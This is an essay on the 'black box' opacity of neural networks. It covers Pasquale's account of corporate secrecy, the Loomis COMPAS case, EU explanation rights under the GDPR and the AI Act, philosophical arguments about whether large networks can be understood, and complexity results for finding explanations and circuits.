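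He calls the result of all three opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". In a note to the definition, he cites G. K. Chesterton's remark that something we can never know is a mystery, which nobody can solve or dissect. By Pasquale's definition, a neural network that no one could ever understand would not be opaque, because its incomprehensibility could not be remedied. Most later writers use "opacity" more broadly, for any system that people do not understand, whether or not they could.

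In his introduction and the closing pages of his argument, Pasquale describes systems that run on formulas that engineers devised and lawyers protect. He does not mention neural networks in either place. He writes that for technology companies, complexity matters less than secrecy, because Google's engineers at least work on a closed system, their own copy of the internet. If such a company opened its files, an expert would have something to read.

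Pasquale considers finance a harder case, in which disclosure is not enough. In a review of *The Black Box Society*, Alan Rubel highlights the finance chapter's distinction between obfuscation that serves illegal activity and opacity that results from complexity. An investment prospectus can run to dozens or hundreds of pages and refer to documents that refer to still others. When regulators demand more disclosure, banks can respond with more complicated transactions. Pasquale therefore wants regulators to limit complexity where it brings no substantial gain in efficiency, and suggests that a transaction too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to allow.

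In *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, published in boundary 2, a critic points out that Pasquale still relies on transparency as an ideal, although he says it is not an end in itself. For deep learning, the more important limit of his account is that he has in mind complexity that somebody introduced and could remove, as when a bank could sell a simpler product. Nobody made GPT-3's parameters hard to read in order to defeat an inspector, and its engineers could not have produced a readable version on request.

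Pasquale's remedies mostly concern what companies may do. In the interview, he calls for much stricter policing of how large firms use data. He says firms should not be able to fire people or refuse them credit because they are ill, or because a secret formula has inferred that they are. He also proposes public search engines, public banking and public credit scores. In the book, he wants independent reviewers to be able to understand important decisions about finance and communications. He admits that such reviews would take time and money. For example, a program can act on a copyright complaint in milliseconds, but a person needs longer to decide whether a website has made fair use of someone's work.

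Some of the harm Pasquale describes would continue even with complete openness. Suppose a lender charges 15 per cent interest to anyone who has defaulted before, because such people often default again. If the high rate itself pushes some of them into default, the lender's records will keep confirming its rule. Anyone could understand this one-line rule, but to find the fault, an investigator has to know how the data came about, as the doctors did with the asthma patients.

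### The phrase moves to deep learning

By 2016, deep learning had become the leading method for recognising images, and journalists were using "black box" for what companies' own engineers could not explain, no longer for what companies concealed. In July, The Verge ran the headline "Deep learning is creating computer systems we don't fully understand".

Davide Castelvecchi, a reporter at *Nature*, published the best-known article of this kind, *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, in October 2016, and *Scientific American* reprinted it. It opens in 1991 with Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student who was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the network learned from a camera and his movements, then let it take over. One day the Humvee swerved when it came to a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

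Pomerleau had built the network himself and had complete access to it, with no company keeping anything from him. But what the network had learned was spread over many connections, and he could not find the cause by inspecting them. Like Ashby's engineer with the sealed box, he had to show it various images and record how it responded. He found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and there was no grass on the bridge.

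Another of Castelvecchi's examples makes disclosure look even less useful. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, asked him to imagine a network trained on old mammograms, labelled to show which women later developed breast cancer. The network might learn to recognise a warning sign, unknown to doctors, in apparently healthy tissue. A woman deciding whether to have a preventive mastectomy would then have an accurate prediction but no idea what the risk factor was, even if the hospital published all the network's weights.

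Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, told Castelvecchi that "we are no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain", which was an overstatement even then. Pomerleau had found his network's mistake, and Castelvecchi described methods for generating images that excite a chosen neuron. Clune's group had used such methods to discover that networks would confidently label black-and-yellow stripes as a school bus. This work showed what networks respond to, but it fell far short of explaining how they reach their answers.

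Pierre Baldi, of the University of California, Irvine, was less worried, since people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. But people have long experience of how other people go wrong, and a human driver who had learned to steer by the grass would be unusual. That experience partly makes up for the lack of an explanation, and people had much less of it with deep networks in 2016.

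### Was software ever easy to understand?

The German writer Kathrin Passig thought the press was treating an old problem as new. In her 2017 Merkur essay *50 Jahre Black Box* ("50 years of the black box"), she agreed that learning systems are hard to understand but denied that earlier software had been any different. She had helped to spread the idea herself in 2012, when she repeated a remark by Chris Volinsky from a 2008 newspaper story about the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Volinsky had said that his team's program had become a black box. When Passig later asked him whether the quotation was fair, he said it was, because the final version combined more than 800 models.

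Her best evidence is a much older conversation between two computer scientists, Klaus Haefner and Joseph Weizenbaum, printed in Der Spiegel (1987). The interviewer remarked that programmers often cannot follow complicated operations in programs they wrote themselves, so they fall back on the black-box model and try different inputs. Haefner agreed that people kept building systems too complicated to understand, and said that a computer that calculates unpredictably is dangerous.

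Passig collects several explanations for this in the English version of her essay, in Eurozine. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought that people might eventually understand any machine, but too slowly for their criticism to be useful. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky pointed out in 1967 that it makes little sense to say a program only does what its programmer told it to when "there isn't any one programmer". Weizenbaum added in 1976 that by the time a large system comes into use, most of the people who wrote it have left. He later gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy that he thought nobody could properly understand. It had about 10,000 lines of code, about a fifth as many as an average iPhone app in 2013.

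Passig is right that there was no golden age of readable software. But a person wrote every line of Globus with some purpose in mind, even if that person had since moved away, while nobody chose the parameters of a trained network in this way. One of Passig's own programs illustrates the difference. In 2008 she wrote some code to stop a Twitter bot from following spammers. It checked, for example, whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link. It added a point for every yes, subtracted one for every no, and treated an account with three points as a spammer. Anyone who wonders about the number 17 can ask Passig, but there would be nobody to ask if training had chosen the number and the points.

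Her history also makes the case for disclosure weaker than Pasquale suggests when he discusses technology companies. If a reader can fail to understand 10,000 lines of ordinary code, a firm that publishes its software has not necessarily explained it, even if the software doesn't use deep learning.

Passig is more interested in how engineers cope. Aircraft have used electronic controls since the 1960s, and a software failure could kill everyone on board. Manufacturers therefore install two, three or four versions of the critical systems, written by separate teams and run partly on different hardware. If one of three versions disagrees with the other two, they can overrule it. Engineers also test systems from the outside with many unlikely events. Passig found that hardly anyone did this with machine learning in 2017. She thought one reason was that its victims are scattered, so unlike the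 passengers of a crashed plane, they do not look like victims of the same fault. Another was the lack of competition, since a prisoner cannot choose which program estimates his risk of reoffending.

### Rules for systems that nobody understands

Pasquale had already encountered the argument that some algorithms are beyond understanding. David Auerbach, reviewing his book, wrote that even insiders could not control the effects of their algorithms, and asked who had time to check hundreds of millions of classifications. In an essay for a London School of Economics blog that accompanied a workshop in January 2016, Pasquale replied that regulators could do a great deal even if this was true.

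Regulators can start with the inputs. However complex a credit-scoring system is, a person can read a list of the data that goes into it, and the law can forbid the use of health records. Governments can also restrict where such systems may operate. A bank that cannot explain its loan decisions to customers could lose some of its banking licences and privileges. Finally, regulators can look at results. Pasquale gives the example of Affirm, a lending company. When its chief executive was asked why it had made a particular loan, he said that he wouldn't know and that the mathematical model had approved the borrower. The company's lawyer added that it wanted to avoid a tool that seems neutral but does not have a neutral impact.

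This last kind of rule works even when the model is a complete black box. If a lender approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and only 42 of every 100 from another with similar finances, a regulator can see the difference in the lender's records without knowing anything about the model. The control on inputs is weaker because, as Pasquale admits, other data can substitute for what the law forbids. A model without health records might still learn a lot about people's health from their pharmacy purchases. His claim that people can understand an account of the inputs also fits a credit score much better than a language model, whose training text is far too large for anyone to read.

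Pasquale suspected that companies found the mystery convenient. They could claim that their data were trade secrets, that the processing was too complex to understand and that the results were free speech, which left nothing for the law to examine. Kroll (2018) later went further and argued against treating computer systems as inscrutable. Pasquale's reply doesn't depend on that argument, because he grants for the sake of discussion that nobody can explain the algorithm. His rules on inputs and results cannot give individuals the reasons for decisions about them, and courts in the United States and Europe have had to decide when people are entitled to those reasons.

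### The Loomis case

In February 2013, someone fired two shots at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin, and police arrested Eric Loomis after a car chase. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered an assessment with COMPAS, the commercial score that Rudin later compared with a list of three rules. COMPAS rates defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to commit further crimes. Chesterman (2020) recounts in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that Loomis and his lawyer could see his scores but could not see or question how they were calculated, because the company treated the method as a trade secret. The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and sentenced him to six years in prison (Chesterman, 2020).

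The judge also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, so it is hard to say how much the score affected the sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, noting that Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it required reports containing a score to warn judges about its limits, including the secrecy of the method. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

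Loomis's problem was the kind that Pasquale wrote about, although people often cite his case in discussions of deep learning. Chesterman distinguishes three kinds of opacity: proprietary opacity, which a court can end by ordering a company to produce information; the opacity of complex systems, which experts can explain; and the "natural" opacity of some deep-learning methods. Jenna Burrell had proposed three similar kinds in 2016. Chesterman places COMPAS in the proprietary group. A court order to disclose how COMPAS worked might have helped Loomis's lawyer argue the case, whereas disclosing the weights of a deep network might not have.

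Chesterman's account also shows why a more accurate score would not have settled the matter. Google's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 with moves that its programmers could not explain, which did no harm because only winning counts in Go. Doctors likewise prescribe drugs that have done well in trials even when nobody is sure how they work. But a court has to give reasons as well as reach a good result, because a higher court checks those reasons for errors, and in some cases a failure to give them is itself a ground of appeal.

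### Does a formula count as an explanation?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain significant decisions about them automatically. For years it was unclear how much a company had to reveal. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* compares the later case law with earlier European guidelines, which suggested that a company should describe its criteria simply but did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

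The question reached the EU's highest court after an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract for €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the refusal followed an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic of the check. Another court had to enforce that decision but did not know exactly what the firm should hand over. According to the Swiss banking-law site CDBF, the administrative court in Vienna thought the customer should receive, among other things, the data and the mathematical formula behind the score.

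In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in this case, C-203/22, that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), so that customers can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court held that neither an algorithm by itself nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It added that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result.

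The small loan model that illustrated LIME and SHAP shows the difference. The bank could send the applicant its formula and pass mark, which would be complete and accurate but of little use to most people. Or it could say how much more income, or how much less debt, would have secured the loan. The second answer reveals much less about the model, but the applicant can check it, dispute it or act on it.

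A company that uses a neural network could not satisfy the ruling by publishing millions of weights and a description of how to multiply them. It could, without understanding the network, work out which changes to an application would have reversed the decision by running the network on altered copies. The requirement to explain the principles *actually applied* is harder to meet. A company knows which data it supplied and what it trained the network to predict, but it may not know what the network does with the data in between. A post-hoc explanation might name a principle that fits the decisions but plays no part in them, as ProPublica's formula may have done with race. The dispute before the Court was about trade secrets, so the judges did not have to say what a company should do if it does not know which principles its model applies.

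The ruling's position on secrecy is close to what Pasquale had asked for. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot simply refuse to give one. It must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025). The Court also rejected national laws that exclude access as a rule when a trade secret is at stake.

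The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This could help people in Loomis's position, where a person uses a score to make the decision, because the GDPR's right mainly covers fully automated decisions. But an organisation can describe the role of a score without knowing how the network calculated it, so Article 86 does not clearly require anyone to explain the network's internal workings.

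It is uncertain whether people can use this right yet. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments that delay much of the Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is outside the chapter containing the main duties for high-risk systems, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A rejected borrower could therefore argue that the right already exists, and a bank could answer that it depends on a category of systems whose rules do not apply until December 2027.

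## The argument that a trained network is too large for a human reader, from 2016

A court can order a company to hand over a network's weights, but that only helps if somebody can understand them. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished this problem from two others in the article *How the machine "thinks"*. One is that companies and governments keep some algorithms secret, which disclosure can remedy. Another is that most people cannot read code, which education can remedy. Burrell argued that a third kind of opacity would remain, because machine learning optimises a great many quantities at once and people do not reason in that way.

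Other writers have gone further. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. An argument for this conclusion might run as follows:

1. A large network has more weights than anyone could examine.
2. No shorter description of the network is good enough to explain or predict its outputs.
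3. People can understand a system only by examining its parts or by using a shorter description.

The argument's conclusion is that nobody can understand a large network. Simple arithmetic supports the claim that nobody could examine all the weights, but a person might not need to if the network has a good short description. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a description exists.

### Burrell's digits and spam

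One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Someone explaining how to recognise a 7 would probably mention a horizontal bar and a diagonal line. Burrell displayed the weights of the hidden neurons as pictures, and the pictures did not show bars, diagonals or closed loops. The network had divided up the task in some other way. Its hidden neurons were few enough to fit in one figure, so the number of weights was not what made it hard to understand.

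Her other example is a spam filter, which is not a neural network. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message, ignoring their order. A person recognises a typical scam email by its story, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it abroad. Nothing in the filter corresponds to that story. Anyone can read the weight of a single word, but the verdict depends on small contributions from many unremarkable words.

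Scientists face the same mismatch when a network learns its own features. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of psychiatrists who help choose measurements from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex. Their colleagues can ask why they chose a measurement and judge the answer by the standards of psychiatry. A network that learns features from the pixels may predict well, but those features need not match anything psychiatrists have a name for.

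Burrell's examples are good evidence that networks are hard to translate into human terms, but they do not show that translation is impossible, and neither network was large.

### Reading 32 billion numbers

Many people now download language models with about 32 billion weights. Someone reading one weight per second without sleeping would need about 1,000 years to read them all, or about 3,000 years at eight hours a day. Reading GPT-3's 175 billion parameters without sleeping would take about 5,500 years.

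A thousand people reading without sleep could finish the smaller model in a year, but it is hard to see what they would have learned. Each would have read 32 million numbers and forgotten nearly all of them. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind for immediate recall. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments and put the limit at about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

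By this standard, even the counting network, with its nine parameters, is too large. A reader can still follow it, because "counter" and "both-on" are only two items. Miller emphasised this way around the limit. He described an experimenter who taught himself names for short groups of binary digits and could then repeat about 40 digits in a row. If each group has five digits, he only has to remember eight names.

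The limit therefore applies to the number of items, and an item can stand for a great deal. Engineers can work this way on a computer chip with billions of transistors because its designers arranged them into adders, memories and other units with known jobs. Training does not have to arrange a network's neurons into units that people can understand. It might do so anyway, but we can only find out by studying networks, not by calculating how long they would take to read.

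### Opaque in practice and in principle

The best-known definition of unavoidable opacity comes from a discussion of computer simulations that predates the deep-learning boom. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process essentially epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". He thought most simulations were opaque to everyone in this sense, because no individual or group could in practice reproduce or understand so many fast and complex calculations.

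But a long calculation can have a short explanation. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, at one a second, would take about 32 years. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in a minute, and a proof of the formula explains why it is right. Humphreys accepts that a simulation's opacity would similarly disappear if mathematicians invented new functions that solved its equations directly. So a process with many steps is essentially opaque only if there is also no shortcut.

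Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never says which elements are relevant. In a climate simulation that predicts a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, the elements could be large, such as the state of the model at each date, and there may be few enough for a scientist to know them all. They could also be single additions, which nobody could know in full, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. The same problem arises for GPT-3, whose elements could be its 96 layers or its 175 billion parameters.

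Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a clearer test, under which a simulation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. They borrowed the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any flat map. To prove it, a computer had to check more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart agrees that simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks the word covers more. He proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

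Beisbart's version suits neural networks better because people who call a network a black box usually want to know why its arithmetic led to a particular answer. They don't usually doubt the arithmetic itself, which another computer can recheck. His version also makes opacity a matter of degree, so a discovery about a network can reduce its opacity without removing it.

Wood and Rebera give separate reasons for opacity in practice and in principle. In practice, a network has too many weights and connections for anyone to go through, and its developers may replace it within months, before a review is complete. In principle, they argue, machine learning is often opaque because the system has determined part of its own program, possibly without human oversight. But the lack of oversight explains only why nobody understands a network at first. If gradient descent had found the nine numbers of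 the counting network while nobody was watching, a reader could still work out what they did.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when a bank could find out why its system refused a loan but does not tell the customer, much as in Pasquale's examples. It is standard when the experts do not know either, and deep when they cannot know, even after their best efforts. Müller is mainly interested in privacy, where the question is often what a system might do with someone's data in the future. He describes researchers who analysed the monitoring data of premature babies and found early signs of potentially fatal conditions. A parent who agreed to the monitoring before this discovery could not have known what the data would reveal. That ignorance would remain even if every network were easy to read, because it concerns patterns that nobody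 has discovered yet.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that no short description of a trained network exists. They point out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but that the trained network has millions of weights. They say that they and their students understand the code, but that nobody they know feels able to grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

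Two games illustrate the argument. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules, applied in order of importance, are enough to make a player unbeatable. In Go, people have long tried to write instruction books for good play, mostly without success, because any small set of rules leaves out many others that would still improve a player's results. A network that plays Go well therefore can't be reduced to a few rules either, and one that does many different things as well as people do should be even harder to compress.

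A trained network is too large for a person to read because it learns from the world, and many facts about the world don't follow from any general principle. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A description that omitted these facts would describe a network that had learned less about balloons.

Lillicrap and Kording also report that engineers at the time could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. A person could read that many numbers in 28 hours, at one a second. Yet they insist that the reduced networks are not understandable in any meaningful sense. If they are right, a network can be small enough to read and still be a black box, as Burrell's digit network was.

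Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking its atoms, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy is misleading because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of events since birth. They accept that a rough description could be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements. They deny only that a compact model could do what the brain does in areas where the environment itself has no compact description.

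They present the argument as a conjecture and allow that someone may one day invent what they call an intermediate language for describing trained networks. It would have to meet a high standard, letting engineers write a strong Go program directly, without training a network.

A large network can still have a short description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons. If every neuron were connected to every other, and to itself, the network would have 25 million connections. But its connections restrict its activity to combinations of six patterns, so six numbers describe the state of all 5,000 neurons at any moment. The network's designers built in this simplicity, and it is linear, which makes it much easier to analyse than a language model.

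Training can sometimes simplify a network too. A researcher who forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday came back to find that the network, which for a long time had seemed only to memorise its training examples, had suddenly begun to answer new ones correctly. This is now called grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network usually becomes less complex when this happens, as measured, for example, by the length of its shortest description.

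Such a fall is possible when the task has a short rule. For example, a table of all the sums on a 97-hour clock has 9,409 entries, but one line can replace it: add the two numbers, and subtract 97 if the total is 97 or more. The facts about balloons have no such rule, so grokking doesn't affect that part of Lillicrap and Kording's argument.

### How much a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated how much information a language model can hold. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The models stored up to about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

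At this rate, a model with 32 billion parameters could store about 115 billion bits, or 14.4 gigabytes. A novel takes up about half a megabyte as plain text, so the model could hold the equivalent of about 29,000 novels. Someone who read one a week would need more than 550 years to finish them. If the model used its full capacity for facts that have no pattern, any complete description of it would be too long for a person to read.

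The estimate is an upper limit, because ordinary text is full of patterns and a model can use the same weights for many sentences if it learns a rule of grammar instead of memorising each one. An experiment with random strings does not show how much of a working model's capacity goes to rules and how much to specific details.

A network could also hold a huge number of facts and use them in a simple way. Nobody can shorten an encyclopaedia much without losing information, but its readers know how it works because the articles are in alphabetical order. A reader who has never looked up balloons knows where the article is, and knows that if somebody tears out the page, the next person to look won't find it. The reader's knowledge is partial but complete in itself, like Ashby's rules for odd and even numbers.

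Lillicrap and Kording's argument is compatible with knowledge of this kind. It makes it unlikely that anyone will find a short description that could *replace* a large network by giving the same answers on every subject. But a short account of how the network finds and combines what it has stored would not have to contain the facts themselves. The second premise depends on the stronger claim that no such account exists either, which does not follow from the incompressibility of facts about the world.

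### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording recommend that researchers study how networks learn. A few equations can express a network's architecture, measure of error, learning rule and optimisation method. People who know these can build new networks and adapt them to other problems, whereas someone who has only the trained weights can do little beyond the original task.

Stein and Raidl define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and of the phenomena that result, such as grokking. The course of training can remain mysterious even when the learning rule fits on one line. They attribute this opacity to three properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to the surroundings, which for a network are its training data.

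A network with only two weights, one after the other, shows two of these properties. Its output is w₁ × w₂ × x, and we train it to return x unchanged. If both weights start at 0.01, gradient descent with small steps raises them to 1. If both start at −0.01, it lowers them to −1. Stein and Raidl give a similar example from physics, a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a small difference determines which way the ball rolls. The network also has feedback, because the slope for each weight depends on the current value of the other, which earlier steps have changed.

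Stein and Raidl suggest that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a method without these properties would no longer learn the way neural networks do. That would limit what anyone can predict about a training run, but not necessarily what people can find out about the finished network. For example, both versions of the two-weight network return x unchanged, since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, and a reader can see this without knowing where the weights started.

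### Finding the smallest reason

A computer can read 32 billion numbers quickly and store them all, so the limits of human memory and patience would not apply to it. Lillicrap and Kording mention that future AI systems might understand networks that people never can. They also suggest looking for a proof that understanding is impossible. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, can provide limits that apply to computers as well as people.

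Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied several precise questions about single decisions. One is which features make up the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of input features that guarantees the decision whatever values the others take.

The bank's neuron from the section on rule extraction is an example. Suppose an applicant has a job, a home and savings, and has not missed any payments. The job, the home and the clean payment record are together a sufficient reason. No pair of features is enough, so three is the minimum.

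For a single neuron, a computer can find the answer quickly by ranking the features by how strongly each supports the decision, then checking whether the top one is enough, then the top two, and so on. For a decision tree, Barceló and colleagues proved the problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case. Most theorists believe no such method exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

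Networks are harder still, because even checking a proposed reason can take too long. Suppose a network classifies pictures of 400 black or white pixels, and someone claims that 100 of the pixels are a sufficient reason for its answer. To verify this, we have to show that the answer stays the same however the other 300 pixels are filled in. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to fill them in, a number with 91 digits. For networks, finding the smallest reason is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe is harder than NP.

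In this table, "easy" means that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A coNP-complete problem is like an NP-complete one, except that a computer can quickly check a "no" answer instead of a "yes". #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are probably harder than any of the others.

| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
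| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are hard to analyse because they can imitate any logic circuit. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which is logical "not". The both-on neuron from the counting network is logical "and". With enough of these neurons, someone can turn any logic puzzle into a network, so a fast method for explaining every network's decisions would also solve the puzzles.

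Barceló and colleagues also proved that, under a further assumption about complexity classes, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. This result applies to networks whose weights do not have too many digits.

### What a hardness proof rules out

These are all worst-case results. They imply that, if the usual conjectures are true, no method is fast for every possible network. The difficult cases may be networks built to encode a logic puzzle, and training might never produce anything like them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability.

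The result for decision trees is a reason for caution about that measure. Finding a tree's smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete, but people can easily explain a small tree's decision by following the path from the first question to the last. The answers along the path are a sufficient reason, though maybe not the smallest. Likewise, a bank can tell a customer about *some* change that would have reversed a decision without proving that no smaller change would have been enough.

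Ordinary computer programs are also hard to analyze in the worst case. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Programmers still understand many programs because people wrote them in ways that make them easier to follow. Similarly, a theorem about all possible networks does not establish how hard it is to understand the ones people train.

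### Finding a circuit

Barceló and colleagues asked which parts of an *input* explain a decision. Many interpretability researchers today look instead for the parts of the *network* that produce the decision, which they call a circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined many versions of this problem. One version is to find a small set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when the rest of the network is removed.

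A circuit that works for one input may not work for all of them. In the difference network, the first neuron detects "x₁ on and x₂ off" and the second detects the reverse. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first neuron alone gives the right result. When the inputs are swapped, that circuit outputs 0, but the right answer is 1. A researcher who tested only one input might think half the network did nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between local and global circuits helps explain why researchers sometimes find circuits that seem faithful to a network but turn out not to be.

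Searching through every set of neurons for a circuit is infeasible, since even 100 neurons have more than 10³⁰ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The problem remains hard in shallow networks, and for many versions it is also hard to find a circuit that is guaranteed to be close to the smallest.

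They also found easier problems that a computer can solve quickly. One is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron that it needs, though its other neurons may be superfluous. A computer can do this by removing neurons from the whole network in a fixed order. The whole network reproduces its own output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must break the circuit. By repeatedly halving the range in which this point must lie, a computer could find such a neuron among 4.7 million with at most 23 tests. A researcher learns less from this circuit than from the smallest one, but still learns of one neuron that matters to it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues the search for automatic methods that find circuits with provable guarantees.

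Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers still know little about interpretability problems, so it is useful to learn which ones can be solved without extra assumptions. They also think the failures of current methods in experiments fit the theory. Those failures are consistent with it, but they could also occur because the methods are poor.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

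Complexity theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has recently turned out to be false. It said that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

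The main hardness results for explanations and circuits do not depend on this hypothesis. Barceló and colleagues rely on P ≠ NP and similar conjectures about harder classes. Adolfi and colleagues' NP-hardness results are theorems that hold whether or not the hypothesis is true. P ≠ NP is still an open question, so the usual reason for thinking that these problems have no fast general solution remains valid.

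The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis makes "hard" a little less alarming. The new algorithms for 3-SAT take less than exponential time, though they do not run in polynomial time, so large cases of an NP-complete problem may still take too long, but not as long as people had assumed. The refutation also weakens the case that shallow networks would not help. Adolfi and colleagues showed that some circuit problems are W[1]-hard, which means they probably stay hard even when a quantity such as the number of layers is small. One popular argument that W[1]-hard problems stay hard assumed the hypothesis, so it no longer works, though its conclusion may still be true.

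### Trusting a network that nobody understands

Even if nobody ever finds a good short description of large networks, people might still have good reasons to rely on them. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers can establish this from the system's record, without knowing how it works.

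Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, test this idea on a difficult case. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make pictures of black holes. Because the telescopes are few and far apart, many very different pictures fit the same data, and nobody can check directly which is right. Processing is also slow, though machine learning could speed it up. The collaboration published its first picture in 2019 from data collected in 2017, and a picture it published in 2024 used data from 2018.

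Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque network here, and have little need to make it explainable, if other methods provide independent checks on its results. They worry more about the simulations of hot plasma that astronomers use to study Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers do not fully understand why these simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A network trained on them could inherit their faults, and examining the inside of the network would not reveal what is wrong with the simulations.

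Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues, by contrast, that transparency is a necessary condition for trust. But he thinks that methods for opening the black box do little to make it less opaque to most people, and he recommends making the people and institutions around an AI system more trustworthy. In practice, this is close to asking for independent checks. Ratti similarly thinks that Humphreys was too pessimistic about machine learning in science. He argues that control comes in degrees, and that scientists keep meaningful control over other important parts of the process even when they cannot interpret what a network has learned.

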